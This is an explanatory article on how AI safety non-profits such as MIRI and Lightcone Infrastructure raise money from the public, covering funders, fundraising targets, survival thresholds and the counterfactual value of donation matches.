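# How AI safety organisations raise money from the public: targets, matching, donors and reputation

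## Who pays for AI safety research, and why some organisations ask the public

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, above all from systems that could outdo people at most kinds of thinking. Some of it is technical, such as testing whether a model will deceive the people who run it, and some concerns policy, such as how governments could verify an agreement to halt dangerous development.

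Much AI safety research happens at non-profits that depend on donations. Many of the donors belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to find where their money or working time will do the most good. Those who choose AI safety mostly reason that a badly built superintelligence could kill everyone and prevent all future generations, and that few other people are spending money to prevent it. If so, an extra dollar should do more good there than in a well-funded field. This argument works only if the danger is real and money can reduce it. Effective altruists disagree about both, and many give to global health or animal welfare instead. The rationalist community, which grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the web forum LessWrong, overlaps heavily with effective altruism and supports many of the same organisations.

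### Where the money comes from

Foundations and very rich individuals supply most of the money for AI safety research. The careers charity 80,000 Hours guesses in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that philanthropists had put less than $5 billion in total into the field by mid-2026. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide together direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

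Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gets its money mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A single grant can be very large for this field. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) describes a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a safety laboratory.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, and sometimes for other funders. It recruits outside evaluators (twelve in 2025) and turns their opinions into sums of money using a method it calls the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the method. For every application, each evaluator specifies how much good another dollar would do once the applicant has a given amount. Tallinn does something similar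 for the evaluators, to express how far he wants to defer to each. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the money. The evaluators argue and revise their numbers during the round, and Tallinn makes the last adjustments.

SFF publishes its totals, so it gives the best view of how much one such funder moves. Adding up the rounds in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and taking 2025 from the announcement for that year, gives these figures:

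| Year | SFF grants, $ million |
|---|---|
| 2019 (last quarter) | 2.0 |
| 2020 | 5.4 |
| 2021 | 19.4 |
| 2022 | 18.1 |
| 2023 | 42.3 |
| 2024 | 24.0 |
| 2025 | 34.9 |

The 2023 figure includes $9.6 million from a sister programme, Lightspeed Grants, and some of the later figures are amounts the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to pay out, not amounts it had already paid. SFF expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Not all of SFF's money goes to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts the 89 organisations recommended that year by subject and puts the AI share at about $29 million.

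Smaller donors also contribute, typically several hundred per campaign. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised just over $1.8 million in a public appeal at the end of 2025. SFF's total for the same year was about nineteen times as large, and Redwood's one grant was twenty times as large. Public campaigns are therefore a minor source of money for the field as a whole, but they matter much more to the organisations that run them. MIRI's appeal, for example, raised more than the $1.6 million that SFF recommended for MIRI in 2025.

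Much more money may be coming. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects fortunes made in AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving, according to Stan. That projection covers every cause and depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares on the stock market. Anthropic has since done so, as Chen (2026) noted in November in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*.

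### MIRI and Lightcone Infrastructure

Two organisations supply most of the published evidence on public campaigns. MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Until about 2022 it worked mainly on the technical problem of building smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. It has since turned to warning people that nobody should build such a system yet, and the appeal by MIRI (2025) centres on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. MIRI has a communications team of about seven people and a governance team that drafts proposals for an international halt. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025.

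Lightcone Infrastructure, led by Oliver Habryka, runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, California. Its public appeal in the winter of 2024–25 raised just over $2.1 million. Unusually, Lightcone also helps build the systems through which other organisations get grants. It developed the S-Process software with SFF's partners, and in 2026 it opened Lightcone Commons, a platform where funders can compare applications, follow evaluators and share costs. Funders pay a 5% fee on grants made there, of which Lightcone keeps three percentage points.

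### What one more donation adds

An imaginary safety group can illustrate four ideas that often come up in arguments over these appeals. The group has $1 million, enough to employ five researchers for a year at $200,000 each.

A *marginal donation* is the next dollar given, judged by what it adds to what the group would have had anyway. If a sixth researcher would produce half as much useful work as the average of the first five, another $200,000 would buy half as much research as the group's record would lead a donor to expect. Past achievements are weak evidence of what a new donation would add, because earlier funding already paid for them.

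A donation's *counterfactual* is what would have happened without it. Suppose a foundation was going to pay for the group's sixth researcher in three months. A donor who pays the year's salary today lets the researcher start three months earlier, which gives the group about $50,000 worth of extra work. The donation adds more than that if the foundation still gives the money and the group spends it on something else.

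Often the foundation sees that somebody has filled the gap, keeps its $200,000 and spends it on another grantee. This is called *funging* (from "fungible"), which means that one donor's gift leads another to give less to the same recipient. The group still has six researchers, and the small donor has in effect paid for whatever the foundation funds next. Whether that is bad depends on what the donor thinks of the foundation. A donor who trusts its judgement loses little, because its next grant should be about as good as its last one. But a donor who gave because the foundation undervalues this kind of work has ended up funding work the foundation prefers.

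Large donors also have a reason to wait for each other to give. As Habryka's team writes on Lightcone Commons, "In nonprofit funding, everyone wants to be last". A funder who waits may find that others have already paid, and can then keep the money for projects only that funder cares about. To address this, the platform splits the cost of each project among its funders in proportion to what each is giving in that round. If one funder is giving $3 million and another $1 million, and both want a $400,000 project, they pay $300,000 and $100,000. Members of the public who answer an appeal have no such agreement, and usually have to guess what the foundations will do.

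*Room for more funding* is the amount an organisation could use well on top of what it expects to receive. If the imaginary group has three good candidates to hire at $200,000 each, and the foundation will pay for one, the room is $400,000. An organisation has a stake in its own estimate of its room. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) is better evidence, because it relies on the judgement of evaluators who had compared many applicants. It lists recommendations beyond the level that Tallinn had paid for and invites other donors to fund them.

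### Why ask the public at all

An organisation with access to people like Tallinn could skip the public campaign. The usual argument against relying on them is that the organisation could have to close if one of them changes their mind. Rowe (2023), in *A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA*, draws on his experience of starting a small animal-welfare group with a few hundred dollars of his own money and later working at a much larger organisation. He reports that at many effective altruist organisations, one to three very large donors provide more than 95% of the budget, and donors of $1,000 to $25,000 are strikingly rare. He compares three ways for a charity to raise $1 million. It can take $850,000 from one funder and raise the rest elsewhere, which is quick but precarious. It can seek $25 from each of 40,000 people, which is unrealistic for a small group. Or it can find 100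 people who will each give $10,000. Rowe prefers the last because the charity can survive losing a few supporters, and if most of them leave at once, it learns something about its work.

His figures are impressions and cover effective altruist organisations generally. A reader replied that salaries have risen so much that $75,000, once enough for Rowe's old group to start hiring, no longer pays for one person at most of these organisations. Many of today's safety groups, whose staff often earn over $100,000, need more than the thirty mid-sized donors who could once support a small charity.

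Still, the worry about independence has some force because so few people make the funding decisions. Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were both evaluators in SFF's 2025 round, in which MIRI was an applicant. They sat on the round's Main Track, whose evaluators accounted for only $46,000 of MIRI's $1.6 million; the rest came from a separate track. Nothing here suggests that they favoured their own employer, but the overlap does show how few people give and receive this funding. SFF itself wants its grantees to depend on it less, and since 2025 it has paid some of its recommendations only in proportion to outside donations.

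An organisation with many donors may still depend on the fortunes of one industry, though. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily invested in AI, as the employees of AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation plainly are. If AI shares crashed, all of them would have less to give, and individual donors who work in technology probably would too. A public campaign therefore protects an organisation better against one funder changing its mind than against a downturn in the industry.

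A more practical motive is runway, the time an organisation can operate on the money it holds. MIRI wants two years of runway so that it can hire people and start long projects with confidence that it can finish them. It expected to begin 2026 with $10 million and spend about $8 million that year, which would give it about fifteen months. Such a reserve is useful because large funders' giving varies from year to year. SFF's total fell by more than two-fifths between 2023 and 2024, then rose in 2025 to well above its published estimate of $10 million to $20 million.

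An appeal also tests whether people want the work. When MIRI ran its first appeal in six years, it had become a different sort of organisation, and it told readers that it did not know how many past supporters would pay for communications and policy work. It said the result would inform its plans, including how many people to hire. MIRI could not have learned this from a foundation's grant. Organisations also sometimes need other donors because a foundation will not fund them. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, chooses not to fund.

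US tax law gives some charities another reason to ask the public for money. Under section 170(b)(1)(A)(vi) of the Internal Revenue Code and its regulations, a charity funded by donations normally counts as publicly supported if at least a third of its support, measured over five years, comes from the general public, government or other publicly supported charities. Any one private donor's gifts count towards that third only up to 2% of the charity's total support. If a charity receives $8 million over five years from one person and $20,000 from each of a hundred others, only $200,000 of the large donor's money counts, so its public support is $2.2 million, or 22% of the total. To pass, it would need about $3.7 million from the smaller donors. A charity with at least 10% public support can still qualify if other facts, such as a continuing effort to attract public donations, show its public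 character. A charity that fails both tests generally becomes a private foundation, which pays tax on its investment income and faces stricter rules. The 2% cap doesn't apply to money from other public charities, so the rule most affects organisations that depend on one individual or one private foundation. MIRI did not mention this rule among its reasons in 2025.

### How far two organisations can stand for the field

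Most AI safety organisations run no large public campaign. 80,000 Hours says that most of those on its job board are funded largely by grants, as it is itself. The research group FAR.AI obtained commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the principal supporters. A group with this kind of support has little reason to spend December asking the public for donations.

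Nobody appears to have counted how many safety organisations appeal to the public, or how many tried it once and gave up. The campaigns with detailed public accounts come from organisations with unusual advantages. Lightcone owns the forum where many of its donors read and write, and MIRI has had a following since Yudkowsky's early essays. A new policy group with a good plan but no readers should expect to raise less than either. Organisations whose appeals failed also have less reason to publish the numbers, so the published record probably looks better than the average attempt.

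## Setting the target

To set a fundraising target, an organisation usually starts with its expected spending, adds a reserve to cover a chosen number of months, and subtracts the money it holds and the grants it expects. The public campaign then has to raise some or all of the difference.

MIRI (2025) showed how it calculated the target for its 2025 campaign. It wanted two years of reserves at $8 million a year, or $16 million, and expected to hold $10 million, so it set a target of $6 million. SFF had promised to match the first $1.6 million dollar for dollar, which left $4.4 million for donors to give.

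A fundraising target depends heavily on how large a reserve the organisation wants. If MIRI had aimed for eighteen months, its target would have been $2 million, and if it had aimed for twelve, it would already have had $2 million more than it needed. In 2017 it had just raised its goal from one year of runway to a year and a half, citing its growth (MIRI, 2017). The $6 million was to fund a larger reserve, and MIRI was in no danger of closing, but the target was not dishonest, since anyone could check the arithmetic.

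The budget is a guess too. MIRI thought its 2026 spending might exceed $10 million if it grew quickly. Two years at that rate would cost $20 million and leave a gap of $10 million, which MIRI chose as its stretch target. Even the $8 million budget included $0.6 million to $1 million for new staff.

Donations also arrive outside campaigns, so an organisation has to decide how much of the gap a campaign should fill. In December 2017 MIRI assumed that its current campaign would bring in a third of its contributions up to the start of 2019, excluding Open Philanthropy's grant. Applying that share to MIRI's published figures gives roughly its middle target of $850,000. MIRI expected to spend $3.5 million in 2019 if hiring went to plan, so eighteen months of reserves would be about $5.25 million. It expected to enter 2019 with nine months' worth, or about $2.6 million, including the grant. That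 left a gap of about $2.6 million, a third of which is about $875,000.

In 2024, Lightcone Infrastructure had only about $200,000 in the bank and was trying to raise enough to get through one year. It expected costs of $4.45 million: $1.4 million for its six core staff, $1.6 million for running its Lighthaven campus, $1 million in mortgage interest on the campus, and the rest for hosting, software and accounting. It expected to earn $2.55 million from renting Lighthaven out, leaving $1.9 million to raise. It also owed a $1 million interest payment that it had put off, so it asked for $3 million.

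Some targets are mainly for growth. In a 2026 appeal, the AI Policy Institute, which runs opinion polls about AI, gave a charitable budget of $3.87 million for the year and said it held about $1.8 million, a gap of roughly $2.1 million. It had spent $1.12 million in 2025, so it already had enough to cover that year's spending one and a half times. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, separated growth from existing costs. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $3.9 million for new work and stated that the group could already pay for its baseline budget until mid-December 2026. Donors can learn much more from this split about what an extra donation would do than they could from the total budget.

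### One number, a ladder or a survival line

The simplest appeal names one sum. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), which studies how to avoid the worst outcomes of conflict between AI systems, asked for $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget, and MIRI (2019) asked for $1 million to keep growing. A single sum is easy to remember, but donors can't tell from it what happens if the campaign raises only half. Apart Research, which trains and supports new safety researchers, sought $954,800 to last about twelve months and also explained that $500,000 would pay for six, according to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*.

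A ladder is a series of fundraising targets, each with its own plan. MIRI used ladders of two to five steps in every campaign from 2015 to 2018 for which it published targets.

The third design gives the sum below which the organisation expects to close and the larger sum it wants. In December 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure aimed for $3 million. With $2 million it expected to carry on as before, take on at least one more major project and hire one or two people. With only $1.4 million it would have to mortgage a property beside Lighthaven, which would cost about $70,000 a year in interest and perhaps $30,000 to $50,000 in lost income. Below $1.4 million, Habryka expected to shut Lightcone down and start selling the campus, unless it received firm promises of more money in time.

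### MIRI's five targets in 2015

For several summers, MIRI had run matching campaigns, in which some of its biggest donors made their gifts conditional on other people's. MIRI announced in *Grants and fundraisers* that there would be no match in the summer of 2015. Soares (2015) explained in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* that the donors who would normally have put up matching money were making ordinary donations instead. MIRI would describe what it could do with different amounts, and donors would in effect decide how fast it grew.

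At the time it had three researchers and was about to add two. MIRI (2015) set out five targets:

- **$250,000, "continued growth".** MIRI would keep up all its current work and twelve months of runway, and hire one to three more researchers.
- **$500,000, "accelerated growth".** The research team would grow to about ten. MIRI would also hire one or two specialists in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science, to build tools for studying programs that reason about similar programs. MIRI's *Targets 1 and 2* (2015) added a scheme to pay professors to visit for the summer.
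- **$1.5 million, "taking MIRI to the next level".** Until then MIRI had mostly hired people who came to it. With this much it would employ someone to seek out top mathematicians, and it would pay more. It had lost candidates who wanted to support a family on one income, according to MIRI's *Target 3*.
- **$3 million, "bolstering our fundamentals".** MIRI would improve its equipment and basic operations, run specialised conferences, retreats and programming tournaments, and start to lengthen its runway.
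- **$6 million, "a new MIRI".** It would set up further research groups to attack the problem of aligning AI from directions quite unlike its own.

The campaign ran from mid-July to the end of August. During those weeks MIRI published essays on its plans and its reasons for prioritising AI, and answered readers' questions on Mondays and Fridays. Donations passed $250,000 around the end of July and $400,000 on 7 August. The final total was $631,957 from 263 donors, the most MIRI had raised in one campaign. This exceeded the second target and was 42% of the third.

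The total was also well above $340,000, the average for MIRI's summer campaigns over the previous five years (MIRI, *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes*, 2016). It is hard to know how much the ladder contributed, because concern about AI had risen sharply in the preceding year, after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and an open letter from researchers. MIRI's winter campaign that year beat the five-year average for winter campaigns by about 40%, so some of the summer's increase probably had other causes.

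Donors had paid for the second step, at which MIRI expected to have ten core researchers within the year. In September 2016 MIRI employed seven, along with some contractors, and expected to spend less than budgeted because it had hired fewer researchers than planned. It underspent again in 2017, when departures kept the team smaller than expected, so money evidently wasn't the only limit on growth.

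### Targets and results

Campaign totals don't all count the same things. The 2017 total in MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) includes matching money. Matching also supplied about 37% of the 2018 total in MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review*, and the figure in *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* includes matching money from Facebook. For 2025, MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports donations and match separately. For Lightcone's latest campaign, the table uses the counter at the donation site Every.org, from *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025). The counter probably misses some gifts that Lightcone took directly.

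| Campaign | Target | Raised | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, summer 2015 | $250,000; $500,000; $1.5M; $3M; $6M | $631,957 | Gifts from 263 donors and employers' matching; no matching donor |
| MIRI, autumn 2016 | $750,000; $1M; $1.25M | $589,248 by the deadline | Gifts from 251 donors, employers' matching and pledges for later that year |
| MIRI, December 2017 | $625,000; $850,000; $1.25M | $2,504,625 | Gifts from 358 donors, and matching |
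| MIRI, winter 2018 | $500,000; $1.2M | $951,817 | Gifts from 348 donors, and matching |
| MIRI, December 2019 | $1M | $601,120 | Gifts from at least 259 donors, and matching |
| MIRI, December 2025 | $6M; stretch $10M | $3,402,437 | $1,802,437 in gifts and a $1.6M match |
| Lightcone, winter 2024–25 | $3M; $2M to survive | Just over $2.1M | Total at the close; Lightcone expected $100,000–$200,000 more |
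| Lightcone, from December 2025 | $3M; $2M to continue as before; $1.4M to survive | $1,457,155 by June 2026 | Every.org's counter, which had a $2M goal; not a final total |

MIRI reached its lowest target in three of these six campaigns. Those targets were $250,000, $500,000 and $625,000, while the three it missed were $750,000 or more. In 2016 it missed its lowest target with a sum that would have passed its second target the year before. The success rate therefore reflects how high MIRI set its targets more than how well it raised money.

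Missing a target also did less damage than the appeals might suggest. MIRI was about $160,000 short when its 2016 campaign closed, and donors made up the difference in November and December. After the 2019 campaign it had between 1.2 and 1.4 years of cash and could still carry out most of its plans for growth. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the $6 million goal, and soon afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million. Lightcone had prepared to borrow against its spare property if the 2024–25 campaign left it short, but it received enough money over the following year to avoid taking out the loan. A visible shortfall can itself bring in donations, which is a reason to state the full need even when the campaign probably won't meet it. However, these examples come only from organisations that survived and had wealthy admirers.

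### Whether to make the first target easy

In December 2016, two months after MIRI's campaign closed short of its lowest target, several people on Arbital, a website for explanations and debate, discussed whether donors hold back from campaigns that look likely to fail. Bensinger (2016), who worked at MIRI, thought this affected his own giving, though he didn't defend it as rational. He found failure off-putting and wanted to click away from it. He also noticed that taking a campaign from 90% to 92% of its goal feels better than taking it from 10% to 12%. The same gift closes a fifth of the remaining gap at 90%, compared with about a forty-fifth at 10%.

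Alexei Andreev, one of Arbital's founders, concluded that campaigns should have more and smaller milestones. Bensinger agreed that the first one or two should probably be small, to draw people in early, with the ambitious ones kept for later, when larger donors have had time to think. But he pointed out that donors may stop taking targets seriously if the first is only there to encourage giving and reaching it means nothing in particular. He added that a low first target of, say, $150,000 might make donors complacent and reaching $600,000 less likely. Donors might also assume that the organisation doesn't need much and will get it anyway. MIRI had left a small target out of its 2016 campaign because reaching it would not really have been good enough.

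Bensinger wondered whether better names would help, such as a "basic target" followed by "stretch" targets, with some other word for a smaller milestone that matters in a different way. Andreev suggested having separate tracks for small and large gifts and trying out several framings on people, but they didn't settle the matter.

The target an organisation displays can change how close its campaign looks to completion. At one point in its 2024–25 campaign, Lightcone Infrastructure showed a progress bar labelled "Goal 2", with $1,622,401 raised out of $2 million, or 81%. Measured against the $3 million that Lightcone wanted, the same money would have filled 54% of the bar.

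Some experimental evidence supports Bensinger's hunch. In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (2002), the economists John List and David Lucking-Reiley wrote to 3,000 households in Florida, asking them to help a university research centre buy computers that cost $3,000 each. They divided the households into six groups and sent each group a different letter. The letters said that the centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the price, and half of them also promised a refund if the appeal fell short. Raising the seed money from 10% to 67% of the goal increased contributions nearly sixfold, because more people gave and the average gift was larger. Promising a refund increased contributions by only about 20%, through larger gifts.

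However, seed money both brings the goal closer and shows that somebody else thought the project worth paying for. Cynthia Cryder, George Loewenstein and Howard Seltman studied closeness more directly in *Goal Gradient in Helping Behavior* (2013). They looked at lending on Kiva, a website where people make small loans to poor borrowers, and at studies in which people considered giving to campaigns at different stages. People were more willing to help when a goal was near, and expected more satisfaction from a late contribution because it seemed to make more of a difference.

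None of this directly tests Andreev's proposal. List and Lucking-Reiley changed how much money the centre already had, whereas a new milestone only changes the target. An organisation that wants the benefit of seed money would do better to secure a few large gifts before the campaign opens, then announce them. People who give thousands of dollars to MIRI after reading a long account of its budget may also behave differently from households that get a letter asking for money to buy a computer. No safety organisation seems to have run a comparable trial on its own donors.

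The campaigns themselves offer only weak evidence about complacency. In 2015 MIRI's donors gave another $380,000 in the month or so after it reached its first target. In 2017 they gave four times the first target, although $763,970 of that came from a single late gift. So an early success doesn't have to end a campaign. But Lightcone finished the winter of 2024–25 with only about 5% more than it needed to survive. Donors may have relaxed once it was safe, or the threat of closure may have brought in money that Lightcone would not otherwise have received.

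### Does money help smoothly or in steps?

One participant in the Arbital discussion wasn't worried about failing campaigns, because an organisation's usefulness should rise smoothly with its income, whatever milestones it announces. If so, a donor can ignore the target and ask only what another $1,000 would buy. Another participant disagreed, arguing that below some level of income an organisation has to cut its staff's present salaries or dismiss somebody.

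MIRI's plans mostly fit the smooth view. In 2015 it said it would carry out some of its $1.5 million plan if it raised only $750,000. In 2017 it described its ability to use more money as roughly linear in the number of researchers it could add. A researcher's salary is small compared with a budget of millions, and reserves make the effect of a shortfall even more gradual. If an organisation raised $50,000 too little this year, its reserves would run out slightly sooner, but nobody would have to leave.

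Closure is a much larger step. Where one exists, the expected value of a gift is the chance that it tips the balance multiplied by what is at stake. Write *T* for the sum the organisation needs, *g* for the gift, *X* for what everyone else gives and *V* for the value of reaching *T*. The gift decides the outcome only if the others fall short by no more than *g*, so

expected value = P(*T* − *g* ≤ *X* < *T*) × *V*.

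Suppose a group will close unless it raises $1 million, and a donor thinks another year of its work would do as much good as $3 million given to the donor's next-best charity. The donor is considering a gift of $10,000, and other people's gifts seem equally likely to total any amount from $500,000 to $1.5 million. The $10,000 saves the group only if the other gifts total at least $990,000 but less than $1 million, which has a 1% chance of happening. One per cent of $3 million is $30,000, so the gift is expected to do three times as much good as it would at the next-best charity, even though it will almost certainly not affect whether the group survives.

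A gift of $20,000 would have a 2% chance of making the difference, so its expected value would be $60,000. From the donor's side, every dollar is worth three in expectation. This resolves much of the disagreement on Arbital, because an organisation may face a sharp threshold while a donor who can't see how close it is to that threshold should still value each dollar about equally.

However, the gift's value depends heavily on how much the donor expects the others to give. If the others are sure to give at least $1.1 million, or can't give more than $900,000, the gift has no effect on survival. If it is the last day and the others will end up giving between $950,000 and $1.05 million, the same $10,000 has a 10% chance of deciding whether the group survives and is worth $300,000. Each donor therefore gains by waiting to see how the campaign goes, but if they all wait, the group will look as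 if it is failing.

The stake is also smaller if somebody would cover the gap after a near miss. A donor who thinks there is a 50% chance of this should halve *V*, which halves the value of the gift. This matters for organisations like MIRI and Lightcone, given what happened after their shortfalls.

During the 2024–25 campaign, Habryka argued that donations would matter most if they kept Lightcone from closing. A reader had doubted that more web development would do much for LessWrong. Habryka defended the development work, but added that the payoff from the campaign was "quite spiky" and that Lightcone was then closer to "going bankrupt by default", so the reader should consider the value of having a LessWrong team and Lighthaven at all. The reader gave $5,000, mainly because of the reminder that Lightcone might miss its first goal. Habryka also accepted that the argument would weaken if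 Lightcone's finances improved. Donations after the total passed $2 million helped it avoid an expensive loan, which was useful but much less dramatic than keeping it alive.

Arkose was a small non-profit that introduced experienced machine-learning researchers to AI safety through individual calls. In 2025 it was weeks from closing and had no one to rescue it. It asked for at least $200,000, which together with its remaining money would keep it going for a year at its current size. At first it invited people to email the amount they could give, and promised to collect the money only if the offers added up to that minimum. After a reader suggested it, Arkose also listed the project on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, which would refund donors if the appeal missed the minimum.

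If a group refunds donors when it misses its target, a gift costs them less on average. In the example above, the group reaches $1 million with the donor's help about 51% of the time, so a refundable $10,000 gift costs $5,100 on average. Its expected value is still $30,000, which is nearly six times its cost instead of three. Donors also no longer need to fear that they are paying for the last weeks of an organisation that is about to close.

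Yet one person on Manifund expressed interest in pledging $8,000 only if Arkose was close to its funding bar. They had little reason to wait, because their money would be refunded if the campaign failed, and the conditional offer did not make the campaign look any closer to success. Bensinger had described the same behaviour in himself.

A lower minimum might have been easier for Arkose to reach. In another appeal, Arkose set the minimum at $75,000, enough for three months while it looked for more funding, and asked for $300,000 to cover a full year. But with a lower minimum, donors might pay for three more months and then see the organisation close anyway.

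Arkose did close. By June 2025 it had spoken to 311 professionals. About half of them gave feedback, and 78% of those said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Arkose had applied to all the major funders in the field and several minor ones. Some told it that it was close to their standard, but it got very little feedback and often none. Its appeal was carefully designed to keep donors from wasting their money, but it didn't attract enough of them.

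## What a donation match promises and what it changes

An organisation that secures a large gift before its campaign opens can announce it as seed money, which it keeps whatever other people do, or ask the donor to offer it as a match, which is paid in proportion to what others give. Appeals with a match often tell donors that the match can double their gift. That is true only if the organisation would otherwise have gone without the matching money, and a reader of the appeal usually can't tell whether it would have.

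A typical pledge sets a matching rate, a cap and a deadline. Suppose a donor offers one dollar for every dollar that others give, up to $100,000, and others have given $70,000 by the deadline. The organisation has $140,000, and $30,000 of the pledge is unclaimed. The organisation can advertise the same match whatever the pledger would do with unclaimed money. The pledger might hand over the $30,000 anyway, in which case the match only changed how the organisation described the gift. Or the pledger might give it to the same organisation next year, send it to another charity that does similar work, or spend it on themselves.

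The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley non-profit that teaches people to reason better, ran a donation match in the winter of 2014 that fell slightly short of its target. One of the pledgers then said they would pay only the percentage of their pledge that other donors had claimed, and would probably put the rest into savings, because they wanted their own pledges, at least, to be valid. This pledger did enforce the match's condition, although any money they saved could still reach a charity years later.

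In the summer of 2015, a donor who had already given about $15,000 to MIRI's campaign offered to match the next five gifts of exactly $1,001. MIRI ran no match of its own that summer. The donor wrote that they were unlikely to donate the money any time soon otherwise, and hoped that this was "counterfactual enough" for people who distrust matching. Other donors claimed all five matches. Since hardly anyone would normally give exactly $1,001, the donor could tell who had responded to the offer, but not what those people would have given without it. Someone who had planned to give $1,000 could claim $1,001 of matching money by giving one extra dollar.

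### What a matched dollar is worth

Take the good that one dollar does at the organisation as the unit. Write *m* for the matching rate, *q* for the chance that a donor's dollar releases matching money under the terms of the pledge, and *a* for the good that a dollar of the matching money would have done in its alternative use. If the donor's dollar releases the match, the organisation receives 1 + *m*, but the good that the matching money would have done otherwise, *am*, is lost. If it doesn't, the donor's dollar does one unit of good by itself. So on average

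good done by one dollar = 1 + *qm*(1 − *a*).

With a matching rate of 1, this gives:

| What the pledger would otherwise do with the money | *a* | Good per dollar if *q* = 1 | If *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to the same organisation now | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Give it to the same organisation a year later | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Give it to a similar charity | 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Not give it to charity | 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

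The values 0.95 and 0.8 are illustrations. A donor might set *a* above 1 if the pledger's other favourite charity does more good than this one. Claiming the match then does some harm, and at *a* = 1.5 the donor's dollar is worth only 0.5. A pledger who gives to AI safety every year would probably have given the money to this or another safety group eventually, so a match that promises to double a gift may add a few per cent to its value.

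The cap makes *q* smaller than it looks. If other donors will exhaust the match anyway, one more gift adds no matching money, whether it comes early or late. In 2025, MIRI's donors gave $1.8 million against an SFF match capped at $1.6 million. If any single gift of less than $200,000 had been withheld and nobody else had changed their plans, MIRI would still have received the whole match. During a campaign, a donor has to guess whether the others will fill the cap, and one who thinks there is a 40% chance that they will should use *q* = 0.6.

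Under some matches, a donor's dollar does less than it would have done without the match. Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist who writes about his own giving, describes an example in *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching* (2015). A foundation finds a charity that is $5 million short, offers to match up to $2.5 million of other people's gifts, and plans to cover whatever is still missing afterwards. If the public gives nothing, the foundation pays $5 million. If the public gives $1 million, the foundation pays $1 million as a match and $3 million later, and the charity still ends up with $5 million. Until public gifts reach $2.5 million, each dollar saves the foundation a dollar, so the real matching rate is −1. With *m* = −1 and *q* = 1, the formula gives 1 − (1 − *a*), or *a*. The donor has in effect given the dollar to the foundation, as in any other case of funging. Kaufman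 adds that a foundation that decides to fill the gap only afterwards has been generous, not dishonest, though the arithmetic is the same.

### Whether it is honest to advertise a match

In December 2011, the charity evaluator GiveWell explained in *Why you shouldn’t let “donation matching” affect your giving* why it would not offer a match. It knew that a match would raise more money, and that some donors planning six-figure gifts would almost certainly have agreed to call them matches. But every such donor it could think of would have given the money anyway, so it would have felt dishonest telling other people that they could double their gift. GiveWell called matching with such money "illusory matching" and guessed that it was the norm.

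It accepted that other kinds of match exist. A project may need a fixed sum, and a large funder may agree to pay part of it only if others pay the rest, because half a project may be worth nothing. But such terms are hard to advertise. If the funder promises $100,000 once others have given $900,000, the rate is eleven cents on the dollar, and the money arrives all at once or not at all. If the others' gifts seem equally likely to total anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million, each dollar has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing the $100,000, which is worth ten cents on average. A funder may also set a condition because, like SFF, it wants the charity to rely less on its money.

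A pledger can also attach a real condition to a gift simply to draw in other people's money. GiveWell calls this "influence matching". The charity then receives two dollars because somebody gave one. GiveWell still advised donors to ignore the offer, because the pledger is steering their choice of charity. Each donor who responds also encourages future pledgers to put conditions on gifts they would once have made unconditionally. One reader objected that the pledger pays in full for this influence, like a supplier who sells to a charity at half price. GiveWell replied that the short-term gain is real but the damage to incentives may be larger.

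Another reader, Guy Srinivasan, put up part of a match for MIRI and declared that he would spend any unclaimed money on partying. This made the alternative nearly worthless, so other donors' dollars really could do twice as much. GiveWell thought it sounded like extortion, and Srinivasan had a lingering feeling that it was. The problem seems hard to avoid, because under the formula a match is worth more when the alternative use of the money is worse. A pledger who wants to make the best honest offer therefore has to be willing to waste the money. Most people who care enough about AI safety to pledge $100,000 to it aren't willing to do that, and other donors can guess this.

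Kaufman's 2015 essay went further than GiveWell by questioning even matches in which the pledger would otherwise have withheld the money from that charity. In the winter of 2013–14 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, offered $5 million in matching money for GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty. The blogger Ben Kuhn asked people how much more GiveDirectly would have received if they had given it $10, and concluded that the correct answer was probably $20. Kaufman pointed out that Good Ventures would have spent the matching $10 in a later year on something it considered about as good, so the donation did little more good than it would have done without the match.

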